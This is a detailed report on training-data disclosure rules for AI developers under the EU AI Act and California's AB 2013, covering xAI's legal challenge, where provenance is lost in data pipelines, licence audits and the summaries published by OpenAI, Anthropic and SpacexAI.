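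A public dataset is one that a third party compiled and that anyone can download free. It counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets the developer used for one type of data, measured after filtering. For example, a developer whose public datasets total 5 trillion tokens of text must name each one with more than 150 billion tokens, but it can describe the rest in general terms. At most 33 datasets can exceed 3% for any one type of data, so a developer that uses hundreds of small datasets can leave most of them unnamed. The Commission does not let developers split a dataset to get below the threshold.

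A developer must list the top 10% of the domains it crawled itself, ranked by the amount of content it took from each. Small and medium-sized companies list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. A large developer that crawled 20 million domains could leave 18 million off the list. The listed domains may supply most of the text, since large sites have far more pages than small ones, but an illustrator's small personal website would probably not be on the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers tell rights holders on request whether they used an unlisted domain.

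The domain rule applies only to crawling by the developer or on its behalf. Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages, counts as a public dataset, so a developer that trains on one of its snapshots does not have to list the domains in it, even though a developer that crawled the same pages itself might have to.

The template does allow some tracing between models. A company that fine-tunes someone else's model reports only the data it added, then names the original model and links to its summary. A developer that trained on another company's released model must also name that model and link to its summary, if there is one. A reader could follow these links to trace a model back through its predecessors. The trail may end at an older model that has no summary yet, or at an unreleased model, which needs only a general description.

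Developers who keep training a model on new data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the new data materially changes it.

### What developers can keep secret

The Commission set the level of detail separately for each source, to protect trade secrets. A developer need not reveal:

- the individual works it used
- the proportions in which it mixed its sources
- the names of the rights holders it has licences from
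- the names of private datasets that are not already publicly known
- exactly how it selected and prepared the data

The Commission asks for little about licensed data because the rights holders are parties to the agreements and already know about them. That is reasonable for rights holders, but the Commission also intends the summary to help individuals whose personal data a developer may have used, companies that want to judge how diverse the data is, and researchers studying possible harms. These readers may find only a "yes" and a tick beside "text" in the entry on licensed data.

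The lack of fine detail is deliberate. The Act's preamble says the summary should be "generally comprehensive in its scope instead of technically detailed", and the Commission concluded that listing specific works would go beyond that.

The AI Office may check whether a developer has filled in the summary template correctly and ask for corrections. It will not go through the training data work by work or check whether a developer used a particular text. It could compare the summary with the technical documentation, but the developer writes both, so a source missing from one could also be missing from the other.

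### Dates and fines

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Article 53 duties begin; a new model needs a summary by the day it reaches the EU market |
| August 2, 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duties |
| August 2, 2027 | Summaries are due for models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Article 10 applies to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring |
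| August 2, 2028 | Article 10 applies to high-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices |

Developers of the older models can also leave out information that they cannot find despite their best efforts, or that would be disproportionately burdensome to retrieve, provided they identify the gap and justify it. The Commission evidently expected that some developers had not kept good records of data they had already used. The ECB, by contrast, refused banks' request for extra time.

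The maximum fine for breaching the summary requirement is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with €20 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €600 million. As with the banks, the threat of a fine may have little effect on developers' behavior if they do not expect the regulator to impose one.

### High-risk systems

Article 10 comes closest to what supervisors ask of banks. It requires developers to have governance practices that cover how they collected their data, where it came from, how they labelled and cleaned it, and whether it contains harmful biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's purpose.

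These requirements cover provenance and part of lineage, but Article 10 does not specify how detailed the records must be. The developer of a loan-scoring system might describe each source and each cleaning step but be unable to trace one applicant's record through them. BCBS 239 left a similar question open in 2013, and supervisors settled it years later. Technical standards could settle the question for AI before the requirements apply.

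Those standards are late, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, cites that delay and the delay in setting up national authorities as the reason for postponing the high-risk duties. Stand-alone systems got 16 months beyond their original date of August 2, 2026. The Omnibus left Article 53 unchanged, so developers of general-purpose models got no extra time for their summaries.

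Many systems may be exempt from Article 10 for longer. A high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin has to comply only if its design later changes significantly. A company that sells a single unit before then can keep selling the same model under this exemption. A loan-scoring system launched in November 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 10. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change.

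The Omnibus also gave the AI Office stronger powers over some AI systems, including many that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. Officials can enter the company's EU premises, examine its data and records, and order it to keep documents. If the company does not cooperate, they can impose periodic payments of up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. Officials could use these powers to test the records behind a high-risk system, much as the FDIC tests deposit data, but are not required to. A bank's financial supervisor would normally still oversee the bank's own loan-scoring system, and may already be examining the bank's risk data.

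One of the Act's privacy safeguards may make later checks harder. Developers may use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias where no other data would work. They must delete the data when they have corrected the bias or when its retention period ends, whichever comes first. An auditor could then read why the developer needed the data, but could not repeat the bias test.

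### California's AB 2013

AB 2013 has applied since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems released since January 1, 2022 that the public in California can use, whether free or paid. The developer must post documentation on its website before it releases a system, and again before each substantial modification. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), which reproduces the law, this must include "a high-level summary of the datasets" covering twelve items:

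1. The sources or owners of the datasets
2. How the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. The number of data points, which can be a general range
4. The types of data points
5. Whether the datasets include material under copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. Whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. Whether they include personal information
8. Whether they include aggregate consumer information
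9. Whether the developer cleaned, processed or modified them, and why
10. When the data was collected, and whether collection continues
11. When the developer first used the datasets
12. Whether the developer used synthetic data

Six of the twelve items begin with "whether", so a developer could answer them with a yes or no. For example, almost any developer that trains on web pages could truthfully answer yes to item 5 without revealing whose copyright is involved. Item 1 looks more demanding, but the law does not specify whether "publicly available websites" adequately describes a source.

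In some ways AB 2013 goes further than the EU template. Its definition of training includes testing and validation, so it also covers data that developers use only to check a system. Developers must give the dates when they first used the datasets, and small companies face the same requirements as large ones. The law exempts only systems used solely for security and integrity, systems used solely for flying aircraft, and defence and national security systems available only to federal bodies.

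AB 2013 contains no penalty. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a legislative committee named the state's Unfair Competition Law as a likely means of enforcement, and that California's Justice Department has requested money from that law's fund to monitor compliance. AB 2013 also has no exemption for trade secrets, which leaves developers and the state to argue in court over what can be withheld. The Commission decided this in advance for EU developers.

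### xAI's challenge

xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued California's attorney general over AB 2013 on December 29, 2025, before the law took effect. The next day, it published a limited disclosure. It argued that fuller compliance would expose its trade secrets. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes the company as calling the law a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

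Judge Jesus Bernal refused in March 2026 to block enforcement while the case continued. PPC Land (2026) describes how the judge dealt with the company's three claims:

| xAI's claim | The judge's response |
|---|---|
| Forcing it to reveal trade secrets takes its property without compensation. | Datasets could be trade secrets, but xAI spoke in generalities. It did not say that its own datasets were unique or its cleaning methods distinctive. |
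| The law compels speech, which violates the First Amendment. | The summaries are probably commercial speech, because they help people choose between products. California therefore has to meet a less demanding test. xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning this claim, but had not shown that it was likely to. |
| The law is too vague, since it does not define terms such as "dataset". | xAI used the word "dataset" throughout its own complaint, and an open-ended list can still give fair warning. |

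xAI appealed, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard the case on November 18, 2026. It had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI. The lower court has paused its proceedings, and AB 2013 remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling would not settle whether the law is constitutional.

At the hearing, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The wording of AB 2013 makes this hard to answer. The law requires a "high-level summary", which suggests a short account, but the documentation is "not limited to" the twelve listed items. California argues that it wants only general descriptions and that xAI has not identified any secret it would have to publish. xAI replies that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data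 to collect.

Both points have some merit. A rival could learn a good deal from the name of an obscure archive that improved a model, though it would learn little from "public internet data". But a more general summary is also less useful to the consumers it is meant to inform.

LawAI warns that xAI's arguments, if courts accepted them, would also call into question California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require frontier developers to disclose safety information. The Knight Institute, a free speech organization, opposed those arguments in *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), telling the appeals court that accurate information about products helps the public and that AB 2013 does not appear to burden xAI unduly.

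### Description or lineage?

Suppose a developer's crawler copies an article from a regional newspaper's website. A program strips out the adverts, a filter accepts the text, and the developer trains a model on it. Attribute-level lineage, the kind the ECB expects from banks, would show which fields and programs the text passed through. Full lineage for the article itself would also record the page address, the date of the copy, each change to the text and the models trained on it.

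Under the EU template, the newspaper might find its domain on a list, but the list would not show whether this article was used. A disclosure under AB 2013 might mention only "news websites". The technical documentation would describe the developer's filters in general terms, and the copyright policy would explain how its crawler handles opt-outs. The developer could write all of this accurately even if it could not find the article in its own data.

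Still, an accurate description requires some records. A developer has to measure how much content it took from each domain to rank them by amount, and it has to know how large each dataset was after filtering to apply the 3% threshold. Counts by dataset and by domain are mostly enough for the AI summaries, whereas banks have to explain how they arrived at each total.

| Duty | What it traces or describes | How finely | Who sees it | Who checks it | Cost of non-compliance |
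|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCBS 239, as the ECB applies it | Risk figures, from data entry to the board report | Individual data fields for key indicators | The bank's board and supervisors | Supervisors and the bank's own validators | Possible extra capital, penalties or removal of directors; supervisors have rarely used their heavier measures |
| EU training data summary | All training content, by source | Large public datasets and the top 10% of crawled domains | The public | The AI Office, but not work by work | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
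| EU technical documentation | Type, provenance and preparation of the data | A description suited to the model's size and risk | Authorities on request; companies building on the model get their own version | The AI Office | Same maximum as for the summary |
| EU copyright policy | How the developer respects copyright and opt-outs | The developer's procedures, not individual works | The public sees a description of the opt-out measures in the summary | The AI Office | Same maximum as for the summary |
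| EU Article 10, from December 2027 | Origin, preparation and quality of data for high-risk systems | Not specified; technical standards are still in preparation | The developer and authorities | The AI Office or a national authority, depending on the system | Fines, plus daily payments for some systems |
| California AB 2013 | Datasets behind generative AI systems | A "high-level summary" of twelve items | The public | Probably the state attorney general | No penalty in the law itself; probably a case under the Unfair Competition Law |

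## How is training data assembled, and where is its origin lost?

A crawler needs a web page's address to copy the page, so every crawled page starts with a recorded origin. That record survives only if developers keep it at each later step. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research organisation, publishes the data and code behind its Olmo language models, so outsiders can follow its process in unusual detail. Other public datasets show where origins tend to be lost.

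### One article's path into a model

The regional newspaper's article from the earlier example would pass through seven steps:

| Step | What happens | Record that is cheap to keep | What can go missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crawl | A crawler copies the page | Address, time of the visit, and the site's rules for crawlers that day | The site's rules and terms of use |
| Text extraction | A program separates the article from menus and adverts | Headline, author, publication date and any licence notice | All of these, if they sit outside the main text |
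| Filtering | Programs reject spam, unwanted languages and poor writing | The rule or score that decided | Rejected pages and the reasons |
| Removing duplicates | A program keeps one of several copies | The addresses of all the copies | Every address except one |
| Mixing | The developer decides how much of each source to use | How often each page appears in the final mix | Counts for individual pages |
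| Splitting into tokens | A program turns the text into numbered pieces and joins documents into long sequences | A table showing which document fills which positions | The link between a sequence and its documents |
| Training | The model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, change with each batch of text | The order of the batches | The parameters contain no list of documents |

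Most of these records take little space. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) ended up with 9.7 billion web documents, or 36.5 terabytes of text. A 300-byte record for each document, enough for an address, two dates and an identifier, would add about 2.9 terabytes, or 8%. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a less detailed minimum record that covers the sources, collection method and licences of each part of the data, the main processing steps, and the versions used in training.

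Text extraction can remove evidence of a document's origin along with clutter. According to *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (2026), the builders of C4, an early web dataset, kept only lines that ended in punctuation, which removed every heading. This rule probably removed reporters' names too, since they rarely end in a full stop. *CORTEX* (2026) describes a Chinese web dataset whose builders kept each document's web address, title, publication date and Common Crawl identifier. Their comparison shows no step for extracting such details in four well-known datasets, including C4 and FineWeb. The address can survive without that step because the crawl file already contains it, but the publication date may be lost. Licences are harder to capture because, as *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) points out, web pages state them in no standard form.

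Filtering removes most of the crawl. Ettinger and colleagues discarded 84.6% of their pool this way, leaving about 38.8 billion documents. A developer that does not record why it rejected each document cannot later tell the newspaper whether a filter dropped the article or the crawler never found it. These records would also help the developer, because the filters make mistakes. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify pages that common filter rules had dropped, and it labelled 31–65% of them worth keeping, depending on the rule.

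Yu and colleagues replaced the rules with a small model that, for most pages, outputs a list of the lines and phrases to delete. A developer that saved this list would have an exact record of the editing. But the model rewrites some badly written pages from scratch, and a list of deletions can't connect the new sentences to the old ones.

In the mixing step, Ettinger and colleagues sorted pages into 24 topics and 20 levels of quality, then decided how often to use each of the 480 groups. They repeated the best pages up to seven times and left out the weakest. The newspaper's article might therefore appear several times or not at all. They trained the program that scores quality on examples from other datasets, including WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. Those conversations influenced which web pages the model learned from, whether or not the model trained on the conversations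 themselves.

### How removing duplicates changes the source

Much of the web consists of copies. Ettinger and colleagues cut their pool from 38.7 billion documents to 12.8 billion by removing exact duplicates, then to 9.8 billion by removing near-duplicates. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) reports groups of near-duplicates with hundreds of thousands of documents each, and many pages that appear under several addresses.

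Developers commonly find near-duplicates with a method called MinHash. A program computes a short signature for each document, designed so that similar documents tend to share parts of their signatures. It groups documents whose signatures have matching parts into clusters, then keeps one document from each cluster, so only that document's source stays on record.

A common processing tool, Datatrove, chooses at random by default, according to *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which describes a Portuguese dataset. Ettinger and colleagues kept the copy with the latest crawl date. So did the builders of the Japanese dataset in *Building a Large Japanese Web Corpus for Large Language Models* (2024). Neither method looks for the original. Suppose that the newspaper blocked crawlers in mid-2021, and that two other sites copied its article:

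| Copy | Published | Last crawled |
|---|---|---|
| The newspaper's own page | March 2019 | May 2021 |
| A news aggregator's copy | March 2019 | August 2023 |
| A blog's copy | June 2022 | April 2024 |

A developer that keeps the latest copy attributes the article to the blog. One that picks a copy at random keeps the newspaper's page one time in three. Keeping the latest copy works especially badly for publishers that block crawlers, because their own pages stop getting newer crawl dates while the copies still do.

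If the newspaper asks the developer to remove its articles, a search for its domain will miss this one because the recorded address is wrong. If the developer crawled the page itself, the article also counts towards the blog's domain in the EU's training data summary. And if the blog has an open licence, the developer may conclude that the article is free to use.

It is unclear how often this happens. In the Japanese dataset, deduplication removed more than 80% of the pages collected around 2020, but in many cases it probably kept a newer copy from the same address, which leaves the source unchanged.

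Some developers already keep part of the missing information. *FineWeb2* (2025) saved the number of duplicates alongside each surviving document so that some documents could be repeated more often in training. The Portuguese team's version of Datatrove can keep every copy and label the cluster it belongs to. A list of all the copies' addresses would let the developer find the article when the newspaper asks, but it would not prove which page came first, since a crawler may find a copy before the original.

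Ettinger and colleagues also removed long passages that appeared more than once, which cut another 14% of the text. Their program kept at least one copy of each passage, but if other sites had quoted a paragraph, the surviving copy could be on one of those sites instead of the original page.

### Datasets made from other datasets

Developers also download datasets that other people have assembled, often from older datasets. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) reports that OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, was trained on research papers from the online archive arXiv that had passed through two other datasets, RedPajama and Dolma. Its web pages had gone through three successive versions of the DCLM dataset. The Allen Institute documented these stages, but many dataset builders do not.

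In *Tracing the Roots*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the missing history of post-training datasets. Developers use these datasets after the main training run to teach a model to follow instructions and solve problems. The researchers used AI agents to read papers, project pages and blogs and identify what each dataset contained, with uncertain cases passed to human experts. Starting from 83 popular datasets, they found 430 datasets with 971 links between them.

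Some builders evidently did not know what they were reusing. One dataset, open-instruct-v1, took in the same source by several routes, and 46% of its examples were redundant. Another, Caco-1.3M, had inherited from its sources 38% of the questions in a mathematics test called Omni-Math. A model trained on this dataset may do well on Omni-Math because those questions were in its training data. The agents could find only sources that someone had mentioned, so the true number of links is probably higher.

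Licences can also change as datasets pass from one group to another. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) uses the term "license laundering" for redistributing a copyrighted work under an incorrect licence. It also warns that the open licences on large web datasets such as Dolma and FineWeb cover the collection but not the individual documents. The newspaper would therefore still own the copyright in its article.

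### Data from suppliers, users and other models

Licensed data usually starts with better records, because a contract names the supplier and the permitted uses. But the supplier may have gathered the material from thousands of authors, so the developer relies on the supplier's records, much as a bank relies on an outside data processor.

Tracing user data conflicts with protecting privacy. A company knows which account sent each message, but it may remove names and account numbers before training. This protects users, but it can prevent the company from finding a person's messages if that person later requests their deletion.

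The origin of text is lost more completely when another model wrote it. After the main training run, Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on a mix of about 100 billion tokens to improve its mathematics, coding and general knowledge. At least 48 billion of those tokens came from sources they label synthetic. Some of this synthetic text has a known starting point, such as questions and answers made from Wikipedia or Reddit.

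A developer can record the starting text, the instructions and the version of the model that wrote the new text, but this record covers only the last step. Anything the model added came from its own training, so tracing it also requires that model's training data. If a model with secret training data writes a paragraph about the newspaper's town, the paragraph may draw on the article, but a developer who reuses the paragraph cannot check whether it does.

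Human ratings need a different kind of record, one that covers who gave each rating, what instructions they followed and which answers they compared. Post-training also often includes reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program or another model scores the results. Much of the text the model learns from at this stage doesn't exist until training begins. To trace it, a developer has to save the model's answers, or log the tasks, the scoring method and each version of the model in enough detail to recreate the answers. Ettinger and colleagues released their datasets for these stages as well as their code.

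### What audits of public datasets found

Researchers have audited licences more closely than any other part of provenance. In *The Data Provenance Initiative*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2023) examined 1,858 post-training datasets from 44 widely used collections. They gathered the licences shown on three websites that host or list datasets, then looked for a licence that the creators had given to the data itself. Legal experts helped them sort the results by permitted use.

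| | GitHub | Hugging Face | Papers with Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website showed no licence | 72% | 69% | 70% |
| Website agreed with the audit | 43% | 35% | 54% |
| Website was more permissive than the audit | 29% | 27% | 16% |

The auditors could not find a licence for 31% of the datasets, so more than half of the licence gaps on each website were avoidable. They attribute many of the wrong labels to people who mistook a code licence for a data licence.

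The figures for overly permissive labels include missing labels. On Hugging Face, the 27% amounts to 505 datasets. For 217 of them, the creators had restricted the use but the website showed no licence. For another 164, the website showed a licence that permits commercial use but the auditors found no licence. The clearest errors were 122 datasets that Hugging Face listed as open to commercial use although their creators had limited them to non-commercial or academic use. These make up 7% of all the datasets and 28% of those with such limits. The auditors also counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence, a classification they acknowledge is disputed.

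Longpre and colleagues found that repackaging had often obscured the original sources of the text. Volunteers went through about 500 academic papers by hand to recover those sources.

More recent audits follow licences from datasets into models and applications. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) examined items with permissive licences such as MIT, which allow almost any reuse but require people to pass on the licence text and copyright notice. The full licence text was missing from 96.5% of the datasets. Even when a dataset included both the text and the notice, only 28% of the models that used it kept the notice. Applications on GitHub did far better, with 74% including both the text and a notice. Software developers have had decades to build habits and tools for this, so the poor records for datasets are probably due more to custom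 than to technical difficulty.

In *Don't Trust the Label*, the same research group (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026) later traced 232,270 chains, each running from a dataset through a model to an application. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one item had no declared licence. Share-alike terms, which require anyone who adapts a work to use the same licence, lasted to the end of the chain in 4.7% of cases. Permissive licences lasted in 95.1%, though some of those matches are probably coincidence, since many applications choose a permissive licence anyway.

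Courts have not settled how far a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it, so a lost label is not always a breach. But it can still badly mislead people. For example, Books3, a dataset of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under the MIT licence.

The problem is concentrated in a few popular datasets. The top 10% of unlicensed datasets accounted for 89.5% of the cases in which a model with a definite licence was built on an unlicensed dataset. The study could cover only models whose publishers name their training datasets, which make up 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. The other models may have better or worse records.

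### Documentation formats and how completely people use them

Researchers and companies have proposed several standard forms for dataset documentation:

| Format | What it records | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Why the dataset exists, its contents, collection, processing, uses, distribution and maintenance | Written answers about one dataset |
| Data card, such as Hugging Face's dataset card | Description, structure, creation and considerations for use | A web page with standard headings |
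| Data Provenance Card | Creators, text sources, licences, languages and links to the original datasets | A summary that software generates for a whole collection |
| Croissant | Files, fields, creator and licence | Machine-readable data |
| Data Provenance Standards | Source, history and permitted uses | Standard fields, from a business group called the Data & Trust Alliance |

Longpre and colleagues designed the Data Provenance Card because datasheets, which a person has to read and summarise, become unwieldy when a developer combines hundreds of datasets. Software can merge the cards. Software companies use a similar document, the bill of materials, to list a program's components and licences, and two of the main standards for these documents now have versions for AI. All these formats mostly describe whole datasets, not individual texts.

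People fill in dataset cards much more completely for popular datasets. Yang (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, analysed 7,433 cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had text in every suggested section, compared with 7.9% of those that nobody had downloaded. This gap is less worrying because the neglected datasets probably have little effect on models.

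The sections on origin are among the weakest parts of dataset documentation. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) examined 321 cards and found that 68% had some content in the section describing the dataset, but only 17% had any in the section on how it was created. 18% identified who had produced the source data. *Completeness of Datasets Documentation on ML/AI repositories* (2025) compared four repositories and found that very few datasets were more than half documented.

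These studies mostly check whether the information is present. The licence audits suggest that much of what people write is wrong, so completion rates probably overstate how much of the information is reliable.

### What fully open models make traceable

A developer who has the full training data can search it for a passage in seconds. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that compares a model's answer with everything the model trained on. The largest OLMo 2 model trained on 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens.

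The tool relies on an index that lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that follow, so a program can jump to the right place without reading the rest, as in a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, the tool finds the longest passage that also appears in the training data. It keeps the longest and least common passages, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the conversation. This takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer, on one machine with 40 terabytes of disk space and no specialised AI chips. For most documents from the main training run, the user can see the original web address.

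The tool shows that a developer can look up individual texts among trillions of tokens, at least if it has kept the data and its addresses. It does not show how hard it would be to rebuild those records for older, poorly documented data. Also, if deduplication removed the newspaper's page, the address could be the blog's.

Exact matching also misses text that someone has changed. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code after renaming the variables and other labels. On samples longer than 15 tokens, the tool did much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source first, because every new name interrupted the match. A paraphrase of the newspaper's article would interrupt matches in the same way.

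Outsiders who can't see a model's training data have to infer from its behaviour whether it trained on a given text, which is called membership inference. Researchers can check these inferences on open models whose training data is public. *OLMo-Detect* is a benchmark for this purpose.

### Was the text in the training data, or did it affect the answer?

Finding the article in the training data does not show that it affected what the model wrote. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat a match as the cause of an answer, or as evidence that the answer is true. A match may be an ordinary phrase that the model could have learned from thousands of pages.

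*Tracing the Data Trail* (2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes between preserving the link from an answer to its source and inferring the source afterwards. A system that looks up documents before answering can preserve the link by recording which documents it retrieved. If the model answers from what it learned in training, a researcher has to infer the source.

One way to define the article's influence is to compare two models, one that trained on all the data and another that trained on everything except the article:

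influence = log P(answer | all data) − log P(answer | all data except the article)

Here P is the probability that the model gives that answer. A positive result means the article made the answer more likely. In the Warsaw example, the equivalent test is to subtract the loan, which lowers the bank's total by exactly €8.5 million. A model's answer is not a sum of its documents, so the direct test requires retraining the model.

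That is far too expensive to do for each document. Ettinger and colleagues put the cost of training their 32-billion-parameter model at about $2.75 million, for 56 days on 1,024 chips. Testing 1,000 articles one at a time could cost around $2.75 billion, and random variation between training runs might still hide the effect of a single article. Researchers can estimate the result without retraining by using influence functions, which calculate how a small change in the weight of one example would alter the model. Liu and colleagues considered these too demanding for training data of trillions of tokens.

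Even an exact measure of influence could be misleading when many documents contain the same information. If 50 pages report that a certain woman became mayor of the town, removing any one of them, including the newspaper's article, would barely change the model's answer. Each page would have almost no measured influence, although the model might be unable to name the mayor if all 50 were removed. If the other 49 pages had copied the newspaper, all the model's information about the election would come from the newspaper's reporting, yet its article's influence score would still be close to zero.

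## What have AI developers disclosed so far?

OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have each published documents about their training data under both California's AB 2013 and the EU's AI Act. The documents describe types of sources, such as public web pages and users' chats, but name very few datasets and almost no websites. A regional newspaper could not tell from them whether any of the three developers had trained on its articles.

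### The California filings

OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* is under 300 words long and covers all the company's systems at once. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), OpenAI touches on each of the law's twelve items, while Anthropic's filing has more structure. Goodwin expected other developers to base their own filings on these early examples. Johnston, in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, quotes Anthropic's answers to several of the items, which allows a comparison:

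| Item | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Sources or owners | Public data, unnamed partners, users, human trainers and synthetic data | Mainly the public internet and unnamed outside suppliers |
| Number of data points | "trillions of tokens" | "billions of tokens" |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio and audiovisual content | Text, images, human preference data, and safety and adversarial data |
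| Copyright | Some data "may be protected by copyright" | Data "may include" material that others hold rights in |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it | Data may include it if the sources do |
| When collected | From about 2018, and continuing | Varies by model; see the system card |
| When first used | 2021 | No date |

OpenAI gives a single date of first use, in 2021, for all its datasets. It had released GPT-3 in 2020, so the date presumably leaves out systems too old for the law to cover. For more detail, OpenAI refers readers to its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. But the GPT-5.5 card describes the data in similarly general terms, as "diverse datasets" that include public information from the internet.

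Johnston argues that Anthropic has not met even the wording of AB 2013. Anthropic omits the dates of first use and refers readers to its system cards for the collection period, but Johnston could not find that period in the card for Claude Opus 4.7. Johnston also thinks "billions of tokens" is far too low. Anthropic's later EU summary for Claude Opus 5 supports this, since the company ticked the box for more than 10 trillion tokens of text.

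Johnston then asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, to write a vague disclosure for a hypothetical developer, using the text of the law and standard industry practice. The results resembled Anthropic's filing, and some phrases were nearly identical. Johnston suspects that Claude also wrote the real filing, which could explain the overlap. But if a chatbot can produce similar answers without seeing a company's records, the answers reveal little about that company's data.

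The filing also seems to leave out some sources. Johnston notes that Anthropic hired someone in 2024 to obtain books in bulk for scanning, but did not list scanned books in the filing. Anthropic did report "acquired physical texts" in the EU template for Opus 5. The California filing also omits the pirated books that came to light in lawsuits. AB 2013 would require Anthropic to disclose those books only if it had used them to develop a system released since 2022, which Johnston assumes it did.

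xAI published its own filing while suing to block the law. Johnston finds it similarly vague and considers Anthropic's the longest and in many ways the most detailed of the three.

### What the EU summaries add

Developers disclose more in the EU summaries, where they must answer narrower questions. The table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and SpacexAI's (formerly xAI) *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), which also covers Grok 4.6.

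| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5 | Grok 4.5 and 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the summary | September 2, 2026 | July 23, 2026 | August 12, 2026 |
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Audio and video | More than 1 million hours of each | None | More than 1 million hours of each |
| Large public datasets | Common Crawl | Common Crawl, and unnamed datasets on GitHub and Hugging Face | No names |
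| Commercial licences | "Other", with a note about partnerships | Yes | Yes |
| Crawler and dates | GPTBot, about March 2013 to May 2026 | ClaudeBot, March 2024 to July 2026 | xAI Web Crawler, January 2024 to June 2026 |
| Main domains crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site, and endings such as .com | Kinds of site, and the social network X |
| User data | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Feedback, and chats and coding sessions that users chose to share | Conversations with Grok, and anonymised data from the coding tool Cursor |
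| Models that produced synthetic data | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others | No names | Grok 4.3 and unnamed others |
| Other sources | Data that OpenAI, its vendors and hired professionals created | "acquired physical texts" | Data that employees, tutors and third parties created |

The template requires a list of the top 10% of crawled domains, but none of the three developers supplies one. OpenAI, for example, mentions "region-specific portals" and "legal and government resources" without naming any. The only website listed as a crawled source in any of the three summaries is X, which belongs to the same company as Grok.

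The crawler's name is the most useful entry for the newspaper, which can search its server logs for GPTBot or ClaudeBot to find out whether the crawler visited. A visit doesn't prove that the developer trained on the pages the crawler copied. The references to Common Crawl are less useful because that archive regularly publishes new snapshots, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic states which ones it used. The newspaper could find its pages in a snapshot and still not know whether GPT-6 Astra was trained on that snapshot.

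Parts of the OpenAI and SpacexAI summaries are interchangeable. Both companies use the same 19-word sentence to describe the languages in their data. Their descriptions of private datasets also open with nearly the same words, apart from the company and model names, though SpacexAI then lists some types of content. The shared wording may be true of both companies, but readers can't use it to tell their data apart.

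Two entries raise questions about the developers' records. For its smaller public datasets, SpacexAI writes "dates of data collection not known". OpenAI reports crawled data from about March 2013, more than two years before its founding, but its California filing says data collection began in about 2018. The 2013 date may come from material that someone else crawled, but OpenAI doesn't explain it.

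SpacexAI's summary improved between versions. In July, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) had a blank space where the company should have described its smaller public datasets. It also mentioned "social media posts" without naming X and gave the source of synthetic data only as "Grok". The company filled these gaps in the August version, ten days after the AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty, but still named no public dataset.

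The size ranges have proved uninformative, as expected. In *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, Maynard compared 11 summaries and found six in the top range for text, including those for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and a small open model with 3 billion parameters. Bria AI, which makes image generators, was the only developer to give precise figures, reporting up to 19.2 billion tokens and 479 million images. Maynard found the six questions about sources more revealing, although Google had answered only three.

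### The first study of the summaries

Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for EU summaries in January 2026, more than five months after the duty began. They used search engines and AI search tools, then checked model repositories, companies' legal pages and technical reports by hand. They started with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral and xAI, and found no summaries. They then used a database of open-source models to find other developers. In total, they found four summaries, plus a file for Microsoft's Phi-4 that followed a similar structure but was not presented as one.

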